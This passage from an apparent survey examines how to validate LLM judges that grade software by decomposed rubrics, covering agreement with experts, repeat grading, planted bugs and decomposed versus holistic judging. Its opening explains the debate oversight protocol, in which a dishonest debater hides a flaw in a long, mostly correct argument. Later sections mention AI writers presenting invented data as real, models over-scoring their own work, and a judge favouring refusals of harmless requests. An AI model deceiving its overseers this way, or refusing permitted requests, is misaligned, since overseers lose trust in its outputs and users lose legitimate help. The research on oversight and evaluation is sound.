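Even a clever critic may have to pick which part to check at random, because a critic can know that a conclusion is wrong without knowing which part of the argument is at fault. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported this problem, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem, from experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. The dishonest debater could often build a long argument in which nearly every step was right, so even a skilled opponent who knew the answer was wrong couldn't find the mistake.

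RSA-2048, a very large number, illustrates the problem. A quick mathematical test shows that it has smaller prime factors, but finding them is extremely hard. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into the claims that it has none below some number X and none above X. At least one of these must be false, but an opponent who could reliably say which would be able to find the factors. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, one reason debaters can't just write everything out is that an AI's calculation may be short, while a version in steps that a person could judge would be too long to produce.

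Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause trouble in practice, because the two arguments look different. The physics debates worried them more, because honest arguments were also long and fragile. One honest argument already had around 30 claims when less than half of it was written out, and the debaters' largest disagreement about any final claim was between about 100% and 96%. A judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only when an argument is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws could make it wrong.

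Software can have the same problem. Suppose the veterinary application occasionally gives two animals the same appointment when many clients book at once. Every function might look correct, and the author and the critic might both fail to find the cause. A judge who saw only the pieces would pass them all. But unlike a judge in the physics debates, a software grader can run the whole application under heavy use. If double bookings appear, the grader can reject the application without knowing which line is wrong. This only works for faults that a test of the whole can reveal.

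Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a form of debate for cases where no such test exists. The prover breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the estimator only has to give the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one of these claims and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. If one of ten claims is false and neither side can tell which, the estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false. The prover can't reliably find an error in those numbers, so it gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw.

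For code, this means the estimator can point to places where bugs are likely without having to find one. The prover then has to supply tests that together make a convincing case, even if no single test is conclusive. Under the protocol's assumptions, the estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using computation comparable to the prover's.

However, the method rejects some correct work. An honest prover is sure to win only if its argument is stable, meaning the conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. An application that is acceptable only if every one of a hundred claims is true would be hard to defend, even if all of them were true. The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem that the team has since corrected.

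The amount of computation is also a problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a bound on the estimator's computation that includes a factor of 8 to the power of *q*, where *q* is the number of claims in each split. This factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten. The proof therefore suits trees with very few branches at each level, but the rubric trees that people write for software often have many.

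## How is a decomposed grading scheme validated?

Before a client accepts or rejects an application based on its grade, somebody should check that the grading scheme works. There are four main ways to check, and a scheme can do well on one and badly on another.

| Check | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the judge's verdicts with those of experts | The judge applies the criteria much as experts do | Whether the criteria cover everything important, and whether the total is right |
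| Grade the same work again | The grade doesn't depend much on luck | Whether the grade is right, since a judge can repeat the same mistake |
| Plant known defects | The judge catches faults of those kinds | Whether it catches the faults that agents actually make |
| Compare the grade with an outside result, such as hidden tests | The grade predicts something the client cares about | Whether the outside result is itself complete |

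### Agreement on single verdicts

Starace and colleagues built JudgeEval to choose the judge for PaperBench. They took partial replications of five papers, some written from scratch and some made by altering the original authors' code. They graded every leaf by hand, then compared five models' grades with their own.

| Judge | F1 | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | $0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | $8 |
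| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

The team chose o3-mini as the judge, which was almost as accurate as o1 at about a twelfth of the cost. Its F1 score of 0.83 is two-thirds of the way from random guessing to a perfect score. The team says o3-mini is still less accurate than an expert, and wants others to test judges on submissions designed to fool them.

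It's hard to know how good 0.83 is without knowing how closely two experts would agree. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how closely a model agreed with people, and how closely the people agreed with one another, in *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development*. Their benchmark, E2EDevBench, gives agents a requirements document for each of 50 recent Python packages and asks them to build the package from scratch. Three computer science graduate students and a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, separately decided whether ten of the resulting projects met each of their 546 requirements. The model agreed with individual students on 76% to 84% of requirements, and the students agreed with one another on 78% to 88%. On this evidence, the model could replace one of the students nearly as well as another student could.

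Scale AI's SWE Atlas covers other kinds of programming work. In its 284 tasks, an agent answers questions about a codebase, writes tests for it, or refactors it (reorganises the code without changing what it does). In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) compared three models with human graders on 200 verdicts. Agreement with the human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.5, so the team made Opus the judge. Its lead over GPT-5 is small, about four verdicts if about half of the criteria passed. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 also produced the work being graded, so both were partly marking their own answers. In a separate comparison of newer models on 1,306 verdicts, kappa between pairs of judges was 0.74 to 0.84.

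The highest agreement with human labels comes from a benchmark that goes well beyond software. *Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets tasks from 89 professional roles, such as checking a chip design or preparing accounts. Human annotators independently labelled 732 checklist items, then settled their disagreements. The benchmark's judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, matched the settled labels on 96.86% of items, differing on 23. Claude Opus 5 differed on 20 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 33.

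The lowest agreement was in *PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), where agents must complete a programming task and satisfy a particular simulated user. For example, a student might need an explanation of the fix, and a shop owner might be unable to install software. Two software engineers labelled a sample of 148 judgements as satisfied, unmet or unresolved. The judge, GPT-6 Luna, matched 71.0% of the settled labels, with a kappa of 0.473.

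### Why the figures differ

These five results use different measures, so the table puts them on roughly the same scale.

| Benchmark | Source of the reference labels | Published result | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeEval | The benchmark's own team | F1 of 0.83 | About 0.66 (estimate) |
| E2EDevBench | Three students, compared one at a time | 76% to 84% agreement | About 0.6 (estimate) |
| SWE Atlas | Human graders | Kappa | 0.78 to 0.88 |
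| Continual Learning Exam | Annotators, after settling disagreements | 96.86% agreement | 0.67 to 0.94 (estimate) |
| PersonaCodeBench | Two engineers, after settling disagreements | 71.0% agreement | 0.473 |

The estimates are rough. For E2EDevBench, I assume that half of the requirements passed, which is close to what agents achieved on the benchmark. For JudgeEval, I assume that kappa equals 2 × F1 − 1, which is almost exactly true in SWE Atlas but may not hold for a different set of grades.

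For the Continual Learning Exam, the kappa implied by 96.86% agreement depends heavily on the base rate, the share of items that pass. Kappa would be 0.94 if half of the 732 items passed, but only 0.67 if 95% passed. Raw agreement is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate.

Some items are also much easier to check than others. Each item in the Continual Learning Exam had to specify one unambiguous outcome and the evidence that would establish it. The judge looks for that evidence in the submitted files and the records of the applications, so it doesn't have to solve the task itself. The choice of judge matters less for items like these, and a cheap model did about as well as a strong one.

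Many PersonaCodeBench items ask whether an explanation is adequate or whether a report contains the evidence this user needs. Most checks during a session also rely on the agent's own messages, so the judge often has only the agent's claims to go on. The published figures imply that the judge caught about 82% of unmet requirements but rejected about 25% of those the engineers considered met. Its mistakes were therefore mostly on the strict side, which the single figure of 71.0% does not show.

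Filtering the criteria also raises agreement, so agreement may be lower with an unfiltered rubric. In SWE Atlas, three experts reviewed every task, and the team removed any criterion that at least two considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. The judge's instructions cover other doubtful cases. For example, if a criterion asks for shared code in a package "such as" a named folder, a solution that uses a different folder still passes.

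The source of the reference labels matters because individual experts make mistakes, which lower a judge's measured agreement even when the judge is right. For E2EDevBench, the midpoints of the two agreement ranges are 83% between students and 80% between the model and a student. If all their mistakes were independent, each student would be right about 91% of the time and the model about 87%. The model's measured agreement would then be higher against settled labels than against one student's labels.

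The labels may also not be independent of the model, as in *sudo L7*, where engineers sometimes saw the models' verdict first. The PersonaCodeBench paper's appendix describes two engineers labelling cases independently, but its introduction calls the reliability audits "AI-assisted review", so it's unclear how much of the labelling people did unaided.

### From good verdicts to a reliable total

A judge can agree well with experts on single items and still give misleading grades. Suppose that *g* is the true share of criteria that an application meets, *c* is the judge's catch rate and *r* is its over-rejection rate. If all the criteria have equal weight, the expected grade is

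G = g(1 − r) + (1 − g)(1 − c).

If a judge wrongly passes 17% of unmet criteria and wrongly fails 17% of met ones, which would match JudgeEval's accuracy of 83%, an application that meets 20% of the criteria will get about 30%, and one that meets 80% will get about 70%. Errors like these raise the grades of weak applications and lower those of strong ones. The effect could matter for PaperBench, where the best agent in the main experiment averaged 21.0%, although the real errors may not be symmetrical.

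A grader who knows *c* and *r* can work backwards to the true share:

g = (G − (1 − c)) / (c − r).

For the veterinary application in the first section, the judge passed 70% of the requirements, with a catch rate of 80% and an over-rejection rate of 13.3%. The formula gives 0.50/0.667, or 75%, which is the true pass rate. But the judge may make different mistakes on a new application. The correction also becomes unstable when *c* and *r* are close, as they were for the judges that Guo and colleagues gave organised but unchecked notes.

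Small errors also add up when every item has to pass, as in the Continual Learning Exam, where levels average about 27 items. If each of the judge's verdicts independently had a 96.86% chance of matching the human label, all of them would match in only about 42% of levels, though the pass/fail result would match more often. The validation sample may also have been easier than the benchmark, since it averaged 12 items per submission.

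*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) shows how far totals can differ when several judges use the same rubric. Seven models wrote small data science projects, each with scripts to download, clean and analyse a dataset and a short paper about the results. The same models then graded the projects on 26 items worth 108 points in total. A project gets zero overall for some breaches, such as using simulated instead of real data.

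All seven models graded the same 147 first attempts, 21 from each writer. For each writer, Alexander compared the average scores from the strictest and most lenient graders, and the gap averaged 28 percentage points. It was largest for the projects by Claude Haiku 4.5, which received an average of 0% from GPT-6 Sol and 2% from Claude Opus 5.5, but 54% from Haiku itself. Fifteen of those 21 projects had received zero because they presented invented data as real, so much of the gap probably came from whether a grader noticed this and applied the rule. A disagreement about one gate can change the total score more than disagreements about all the other items combined.

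The graders were much better at ranking projects. Excluding Haiku, their scores correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.99, so they mostly put the projects in a similar order. A client who wants the best of several applications might get a good answer from any of these graders. But a client with a 60% pass mark might accept an application with one grader and reject it with another.

The models scored their own final projects about nine points higher on average than the other graders did. The gap was 37 points for Haiku, while Opus 5.5 scored its own projects seven points lower. Part of this is general leniency, since the models that favoured their own work also tended to give everyone higher scores. Grading with a different model from the one that wrote the application avoids the problem.

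### Grading the same work again

When a judge grades the same work several times, the results show how much of the grade is random. They differ a lot between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Number of verdicts | Repeats | Share with the same verdict every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual Learning Exam | 556 | 3 | 99.5% |
| SWE Atlas | 510 | 5 | 99.2% |
| PersonaCodeBench, work by GPT-6.1 Sol | 73 | 3 | 91.8% |
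| E2EDevBench | All requirements | 3 | About 81% (estimate) |
| PersonaCodeBench, work by GLM-5.3 | 36 | 3 | 75.0% |

The estimate for E2EDevBench comes from the results for its best system. The published averages imply that each project had about 58 requirements. In all three runs, the judge marked 31 as implemented and 16 as not implemented, so it gave mixed verdicts on about 11. Zeng and colleagues count a requirement as implemented only if all three runs mark it as implemented, which gave this system a score of 53.5%. If they had counted half of the mixed verdicts as passes, it would have scored about 63%. The rule for handling disagreement therefore changes the grade by more than many of the differences between agents.

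In PersonaCodeBench, the same judge gave mixed verdicts three times as often on GLM-5.3's work as on GPT-6.1 Sol's. The agents produced different evidence and reached different requirements, so GLM-5.3's work may have contained more borderline cases. Repeatability depends on both the judge and the type of work, so a grader should measure it on applications like the one being graded. The PersonaCodeBench figures leave out 20 decisions that didn't have three votes.

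High repeatability can be misleading. Among Alexander's graders, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave identical scores most often, with the same total in all three gradings for 33% of final projects. But it also gave 100% to about half of the projects it graded, and a grader that gives nearly everything full marks will usually repeat its scores.

The repeats also need to include the search for evidence. In one PersonaCodeBench session, an agent had to explain a fix to a student. During the session, the judge marked the requirements for a worked example, an explanation of the fix and a self-check as satisfied. The final check marked all three as unmet, with only two of its nine votes in favour. The two checks saw different evidence, so neither is clearly right. Repeating only the verdict on one fixed set of files might have made the judge look very consistent.

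Alexander found that three overall scores from the same grader for the same project differed by almost four percentage points on average, which is enough to hide real progress. The writers revised their projects twice after receiving feedback, and 51% of the score changes after the second revision were within the grader's variation.

### Planting defects

A planted defect is a fault that somebody puts into a piece of work to test whether the judge finds it. In 2024, OpenAI hired people to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as a reviewer would, then used these examples to train a model to criticise code. Planted bugs are useful because the person who inserted them knows exactly what is wrong, whereas nobody has a complete list of the natural bugs in a large program.

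Alexander took one finished project that ran and scored well, planted seven faults in it one at a time, and had every model grade each copy. Only the simulated-data fault changed the score substantially. The rubric gives zero for simulated data, so this fault could have a large effect. The others may have been hard to see in the total even if the graders noticed them, because an average item is worth 1/26 of the grade, or about 3.8 points, almost the same as the random variation between repeated gradings. To test a planted fault, checking the verdict on the criterion it should fail is therefore better than looking for a drop in the total. If the verdict doesn't change, either the judge missed the fault or no criterion covers it.

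A good test also includes work that should pass. Wang and colleagues used 133 cases to test a program that checks the format of an agent's closing report. The cases included reports at the 180-word limit and one word over it. The program accepted all 30 valid reports, rejected all 93 invalid ones, and correctly returned "unresolved" for the ten with no evidence. This is strong evidence that the program enforces the format, but it doesn't show whether a report's claims are true.

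SWE Atlas uses planted defects to grade tests that agents write. The tests must pass on the working code and fail when the benchmark replaces the body of the relevant function with a stub that does nothing useful. The team calls this a coarse check. If the stub raises an error, even a test that calls the function without checking the result would fail and appear to have caught the defect. Agents' tests passed this check 10 to 15 percentage points more often than they met the mandatory criteria, mainly because the tests missed unusual cases.

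Natural faults are more varied than the ones people usually plant. Zeng and colleagues classified the requirements that their agents failed to meet:

| What went wrong | Share |
|---|---|
| The feature was missing entirely | 32.4% |
| The feature was only partly built | 18.1% |
| The feature was complete but behaved incorrectly | 34.1% |
| Another part that the feature depends on was broken or missing | 15.3% |

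People often plant a bug by changing a line of working code, such as turning "24 hours" into "23 hours". Such bugs resemble the third row of the table, but about half of the natural failures were omissions or unfinished features. A planted bug is also usually the only fault in a program, while a weak application may have dozens of faults that hide or cause one another. The catch rate on planted bugs can therefore be much higher than the rate on an agent's real output. The five models that Kumar, Bararia and Raj tested did far better on planted bugs than on real changes, although faulty labels explain part of the gap.

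Planting more realistic faults would improve the test. For the veterinary application, a tester could delete the reminder feature, leave half of the invoice page unfinished, or stop the cancellation code from passing cancelled appointments to the reminder code. They could also plant several faults at once to see whether the judge stops after finding one.

### Comparing grades with an outside result

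Hidden tests are the most common outside result for validating software grades. Gerek and colleagues used them to check that their rubrics usually scored working fixes above failing ones. Hidden tests are easier to use for a bug fix than for a new application, because tests written for one program usually won't run on another with different files and function names.

Zeng and colleagues dealt with this by having another agent adapt the original package's tests to each new program, without letting it change the program. The programs passed 93% of the tests their own developers wrote, but only 60% of the adapted ones. Some of the failures may come from mistakes in the adaptation. For the veterinary application, which has no original version, the tests could run through the finished pages, where function names don't matter.

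The judge must give its verdicts without seeing the outside result used to check them. The E2EDevBench judge saw the test results when deciding whether a program met each requirement. That is a sensible way to grade, but a match between its grades and the tests would then be weak evidence that the judge is accurate. For the same reason, Guo and colleagues' judges looked almost perfect when they saw the official test results.

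Criteria can also disagree with tests because they catch problems that tests miss. SWE Atlas grades refactoring tasks with both tests and criteria such as removing old code and reducing duplication. With tests alone, every model would have passed 60% to 80% of the tasks. Pass rates on the mandatory criteria were roughly 15 to 40 points lower, because tests can confirm that the program still behaves the same but not that the cleanup is complete.

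Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of result for 1,962 attempts at PersonaCodeBench tasks:

| | Passed the task's tests | Failed the task's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Met the user's requirements | 695 | 491 |
| Did not meet them | 179 | 597 |

Of the attempts that met the user's requirements, 59% passed the tests, compared with 23% of those that did not meet them. The two results are clearly related, but 179 of the 874 attempts that passed the tests (20.5%) failed the user's requirements. A client might see these failures as real faults that the tests missed, or the judge might have been too strict. The table doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Many attempts also come from different models doing the same tasks, so the attempts are not independent.

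When criteria go beyond what tests can measure, the grades have to be checked against the decisions of people who would use or maintain the software, as in METR's study of merge decisions. The maintainers' decisions in that study were noisy, so even a perfect grading scheme would sometimes disagree with them.

### A minimal protocol

These results suggest a short procedure for checking a grading scheme before anyone relies on it:

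1. Fix the criteria, the judge and its instructions, the way it finds evidence and the aggregation rule. Adjust them on one set of applications and validate them on another. If any of them changes later, including the version of the judge model, repeat the checks.
2. Have two experts label the same criteria separately, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and then settle their disagreements. Use several applications of different quality, so that the sample includes plenty of passes and failures.
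3. Report the judge's catch rate, over-rejection rate and kappa, with the kappa between the two experts for comparison. Report the gates separately, since one wrong verdict on a gate can decide the whole grade.
4. Grade each application at least three times from the beginning, including the search for evidence. Give the range of the totals, and don't treat smaller differences between applications as real.
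5. Take a working application and plant faults of the kinds that agents produce, including omissions and features that fail only together. Check that the right verdicts change and that an untouched copy still passes.
6. Compare the final grades with an outside result that the judge has not seen, such as hidden tests or a user's decision to accept the application. If the scheme has a pass mark, count how often the two decisions differ.

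The second step takes the most work. If a judge's catch rate is about 80%, measuring it on ten broken requirements gives a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 10 points takes about 62 broken requirements. If one requirement in four is broken, the experts need to label about 250 requirements to find that many, the number in six to seven applications the size of the veterinary one. Requirements from the same application tend to fail together, so it would be safer to use more applications and label fewer requirements in each. For comparison, the three students who checked E2EDevBench made 1,638 judgements in total.

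PersonaCodeBench comes closer to the full procedure than the other benchmarks here. It uses expert labels, repeated votes, deliberately invalid cases and a comparison with tests. But Wang and colleagues ran each check on a different set of records, and the invalid cases tested only a format checker, so the results can't be combined into one estimate of how often the final grade is wrong.

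## Does decomposition beat a single overall judgement?

Neither approach has been consistently better in experiments so far. A single judgement guided by a good rubric has usually matched or beaten a decomposed one at lower cost, but decomposition has done clearly better when the judge had to notice that something was missing. Almost all of these experiments used short texts, not codebases.

### The case for each side

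A judge that forms one overall impression can be swayed by the amount of material in an answer. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) describes a 12,000-token answer to a question about simulating an electric field when a molecule's direction is uncertain. The answer covered a lot of related software but gave only a few sentences to the uncertain direction. A model judge gave it 9.26 out of 10, and a human gave it 5.87. A judge asked specifically whether the answer explained how to handle the unknown direction would have been less likely to reward the other material.

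Splitting also leaves a record, so two graders who disagree can recheck only the criteria on which they differ.

However, a holistic judge can recognise when one fault makes everything else worthless, whereas an aggregation rule must be written to handle that fault in advance. The holistic judge also reads the work once instead of forty times. A capable model may split the task itself as it reasons, particularly if its prompt lists the criteria. In these studies, "holistic" ranges from a bare request for a score to a detailed rubric applied in one pass, so a decomposed method can beat the bare request without beating the rubric.

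### What makes a comparison fair

A fair comparison gives the decomposed judge and the holistic judge the same amount of computation. Otherwise it mixes the effect of splitting the judgement with the effect of extra effort. At about ten tokens per line, the veterinary application's 20,000 lines come to 200,000 tokens, so a judge that rereads all the code for each of forty criteria reads 8 million. A holistic judge could use the same 8 million tokens to grade the application forty times and average the results.

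Decomposition can require many more judgements than a single overall assessment. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports a rerun of Recursive Rubric Decomposition, the Meta method that keeps splitting criteria until they separate sample answers. For 1,147 pairs of answers, the method made 273,232 judgements of sample answers, or about 238 per pair, before it scored any of the answers being compared. It then picked the better answer 57.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

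The judges being compared also need the same information. For example, much of the Scale AI rubrics' advantage over a model's direct estimate came from letting the agent that wrote the rubrics read the project's code.

Unequal tuning is easy to overlook when comparing decomposed and holistic judging. Marcheggiani and colleagues reported in September 2026 that decomposed judging brought no gain over a fair baseline, and attributed earlier gains partly to training on human labels. Labels can teach a method how strict the human graders are and what they care about, which would help a holistic judge too. A fair test would therefore give both judges the same labelled examples.

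### Splitting the answer or splitting the requirements

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, matched the inputs and the level of detail in the instructions, and reported the tokens each method used. A judge saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decided whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partly or not at all. It did this in one call, in one of these ways:

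- split the candidate into claims and look for each one in the reference
- apply a holistic rubric that covers correctness, completeness and unsupported detail
- split the reference into claims and look for each one in the candidate.

The table shows accuracy on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions whose full answers have several parts. Half of the candidate answers were copies of the reference, and the rest covered only the first half of the expected answers.

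| Judge | Split the candidate | Holistic rubric | Split the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5% | 81.0% | Not tested |

Splitting the candidate scored 7.25 to 15.5 points lower than the holistic rubric and used more tokens. Splitting the reference scored 12.5 to 21.3 points higher than the holistic rubric and used about 28% more tokens.

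An incomplete answer can be right in everything it includes, so a judge that checks only its claims finds nothing wrong. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of the incomplete answers when it split the candidate answer, but 87% when it split the reference answer. In a smaller test, telling the judge to consider completeness did not close the gap between splitting the candidate answer and using the holistic rubric.

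For software, splitting the candidate is like reviewing an application file by file, which tends to miss omissions, while splitting the reference is like working down a rubric tree. This part of the result should carry over to large codebases because it depends on what the judge is told to look for, not on the length of the work.

Splitting the candidate answer scored 0.5 to 3.25 points higher than the holistic rubric on TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are common misconceptions that contradict the reference. The lead was statistically significant for only two of the four judges.

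The 97.5% probably overstates how well the rubric-tree approach works, since Zhang made the incomplete answers by cutting a list in half, an omission that a judge working down the reference will notice. The method did much worse on 100 answers that Claude models wrote. Depending on the judge and the writer, it accepted only 16% to 38% of the full answers, though many of these may not have covered everything in the reference.

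The ranking also depended on whether an omission counted as a fault. Zhang labelled 60 answers by hand and was more forgiving, accepting for example an answer that gave the date the 13th Amendment was ratified but not the date it was passed. By these labels, splitting the candidate got 54 or 55 right, the holistic rubric 52 or 53, and splitting the reference 50 to 52. These differences are tiny and come from one person's labels. The stricter standard fits software better, as long as the criteria contain only what the client asked for, because a client who ordered software with reminders would count their absence as a fault.

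### The choice of yardstick

The largest reported advantage for decomposition comes from legal questions. *Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) tested DeCE, a method in which a model turns an expert's answer into a list of required points and checks a candidate answer against each. The model also splits the candidate answer into claims and checks each against the expert's answer. The first check gives recall and the second gives precision, and DeCE combines them into F2, a version of F1 that gives recall more weight.

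DeCE's scores had a correlation of 0.78 with those of legal experts, compared with 0.35 for a judge that gave one score from 0 to 4. Both used the same model and saw the expert's answer. However, the experts had also produced the scores in this comparison by assessing precision and recall separately. When experts gave one overall score instead, the result reversed:

| Automatic judge | Correlation with experts' split scores | Correlation with experts' overall scores |
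|---|---|---|
| DeCE | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| One overall score | 0.35 | 0.59 |

Each method agreed better with experts who used the same grading approach. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the split scores cover 100 answers from five models and the overall scores cover more than 200 answers from GPT-4o alone. Only one expert graded each answer, so agreement between experts is unknown. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a later model that uses DeCE as a judge, repeats the 0.35 figure for the single-score judge.

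DeCE's advantage over other methods that report precision and recall came mainly from finding omissions. GPTScore, which uses generic criteria, correlated with experts as well as DeCE did on precision (0.69), but less well on recall (0.56, compared with 0.80 for DeCE). A list of specific requirements seems to help most with identifying what is missing, which is consistent with Zhang's results on ASQA.

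A comparison for software could make the same mistake. If engineers mark forty criteria and a model marks the same forty, a split grade will probably match theirs better than an overall impression would. That closer match doesn't show that the split grade better predicts whether the client will accept the application.

### Five methods on four benchmarks

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), compared five ways of grading open-ended work with a model. The simplest put the whole rubric into one prompt. Two others split the judgement. "Criteria decomposition" turned a general rubric into a small weighted tree, and "list of items" made a separate call for each required element and counted the passes. The other two rewrote the prompt, and neither gave a consistent improvement.

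Criteria decomposition did worse than the single rubric for all five judge models on both benchmarks where the team tried it. On school essays, its average error was 0.2 to 4.4 points higher on a 100-point scale. On HarmBench, where judges decide whether a model carried out a harmful request, decomposition's error was 1.7 to 2.9 times as large. Splitting a nearly yes-or-no question into nine weighted parts probably gave partial credit where the experts gave none. The team had also tuned the weights on 85 artificial examples, which may not have resembled the real ones.

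The list of items is closer to the leaf criteria in software grading. The table shows its average error, as a percentage of the scoring scale, on answers to biology questions (BioTAQ) and on records of AI agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software (TwistDNA).

| Judge | BioTAQ, single rubric | BioTAQ, item by item | TwistDNA, single rubric | TwistDNA, item by item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
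| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3 | 15.5 | 6.0 | 8.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5 | 14.8 | 10.5 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2 | 13.6 | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 13.1 | 14.6 | 4.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0 | 14.4 | 3.8 | 8.6 |

On BioTAQ, where a question can have up to 22 required elements, grading item by item helped the three smaller judge models and slightly hurt the two larger ones. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models have trouble tracking many criteria at once. But on TwistDNA, the single rubric did better with every judge.

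TwistDNA is the more relevant benchmark for coding agents because its records can be tens of thousands of tokens long. But it has only 70 records, and the two methods' margins of error overlap for every judge. The judges are also older models that don't reason at length before answering. The result is a reason to doubt that splitting is always better for long work, but it isn't strong evidence that a single judgement is better.

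The report's headline result is a 9 to 25 point reduction in errors for the single rubric compared with weaker judge models, not with the split methods. On TwistDNA, the single rubric beat item-by-item grading by two to five points.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tests one part of this question by giving the same judge the same criteria, either one per call or all together. On 819 verdicts about 121 chemistry answers, one judge's accuracy was 77.8% with separate calls and 0.9 points lower with a single call (95% interval: 3.4 points lower to 1.7 points higher), so any benefit from separate calls was small. With so few criteria (about seven per answer), grading them together may not make the judge less accurate.

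### Tests on code

The best-known early result for code supports a simple kind of decomposition. *CODEJUDGE* (Tong and Zhang, 2024) had a model list the required behaviour, compare it with the code and report anything missing. A second step used that report to judge the code correct or incorrect. For partial credit, the model looked for eight types of error, and a formula subtracted more for the serious ones.

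In one example, a function should sort the letters of each word alphabetically. An earlier method, which asked for one score from 0 to 4, gave 2.0 both to an almost correct version and to an empty function. CodeJudge gave the almost correct version 0.50 out of 1 and the empty function zero. Across four datasets, its scores usually correlated with the true results 12.1% to 41.8% more strongly than those of existing methods.

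CodeJudge was tested on short programs, and many of the methods it beat only measured how similar the code looked to a known solution. Its gain over the method that gave a single score may also have come from having the model write an analysis before its verdict, which many current models do anyway. The results are therefore good evidence for analysing code before judging it, but weak evidence that a separate verdict for each requirement is better than one careful review.

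*SESSE* (Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef, 2026), a study from Apple, split the judgement much more finely. A judge first chose the better answer in each of 1,985 labelled pairs. The system turned the judge's mistakes into narrow questions and sorted them into 25 groups. For a new pair, the judge answered the relevant questions with A, B or "not applicable", and the majority decided the result. The table shows accuracy on up to 1,000 new pairs, excluding tied votes.

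| Judge | One overall choice | Many narrow questions | Tied votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.5% | 93.3% | 3.5% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.0% | 82.0% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 69.8% | 66.3% | 21.3% |

The difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash could easily be chance, but the other two judges did significantly worse with the narrow questions. Leaving out ties also understates the loss. If a coin toss settled ties, Qwen2-VL-7B's deficit would grow from 3.5 points to about 6.3. The split method had labelled examples to learn from and used up to 282 calls per pair, while the overall judge had no labelled examples and used one call. An equal comparison would probably have favoured the overall judge more.

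Lee and colleagues say that narrow questions can't replace running a program or following a derivation, and that this caused most of the losses on code and reasoning. But the overall judge couldn't run the code either, so not running it can't fully explain why that judge did better. The overall judge may have followed the program's logic from start to finish, while the narrow questions covered separate properties.

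Splitting did raise Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 75.9% to 91.5% on one group of safety questions, where the better answer refuses a harmful request. However, accuracy fell by about a quarter on another group, where the request sounds dangerous but is harmless. The safety criteria may have made the judge favour refusals even of harmless requests, much as organised notes made Guo and colleagues' judges reject good and bad fixes alike.

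Whether splitting helps can also depend on how a system uses the small verdicts. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026), the same scores from one small judge made the choice of answers to reasoning problems either 10 points less accurate than a majority vote among the candidates or 6.7 points more accurate, depending on how the scores were used. Adding decomposed scores into one number didn't help, but using them to sort the candidates into groups did. The better rule kept the majority's answer unless specific evidence supported another. It changed 8 of 30 answers and never replaced a right one with a wrong one. The test was very small, but it suggests that verdicts may still be useful as gates even when their weighted mean performs poorly.

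### Qualities that belong to the whole

Some requirements, such as a consistent design, don't belong to any single file or feature. Chen and colleagues' benchmark, LongJudgeBench, compares model judges with expert judgements on documents that raise this problem, including research reports, scientific surveys and stories. It has 1,966 texts averaging about 9,250 tokens.

The best judge was right 67.4% of the time. The average over all models and settings was 56.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two texts. Longer texts were harder to judge in three of the six datasets, and the other three showed no consistent pattern.

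Adding a rubric to the prompt raised accuracy on one set of research reports from 54.8% to 70.8%, and on another from 41.8% to 47.9%. Experts ranked the scientific surveys, the longest texts, separately for structure and content. Averaged over the eight judges, a rubric raised accuracy on structure from about 54.5% to 61.8%, but lowered it on content from 58.1% to 49.4%. Written criteria can therefore help in judging structure, which is a quality of the whole text, and hurt in judging content, which seems easier to break into parts.

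In every setting, though, the judge gave its verdict on the complete text in one pass, so the experiment shows the effect of giving a holistic judge a rubric, not of making a separate call for each criterion. Chen and colleagues also name consistency between sections as a challenge, but they don't score it separately in the main results.

A grader can combine the two approaches by adding a criterion about the whole output and giving the judge everything needed to check it. For the veterinary application, this might be "every part of the application treats a cancelled appointment the same way". The judge would need the booking, reminder and invoice code together, or a running copy in which it could cancel an appointment and see what each part did.

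### No direct test on a large codebase

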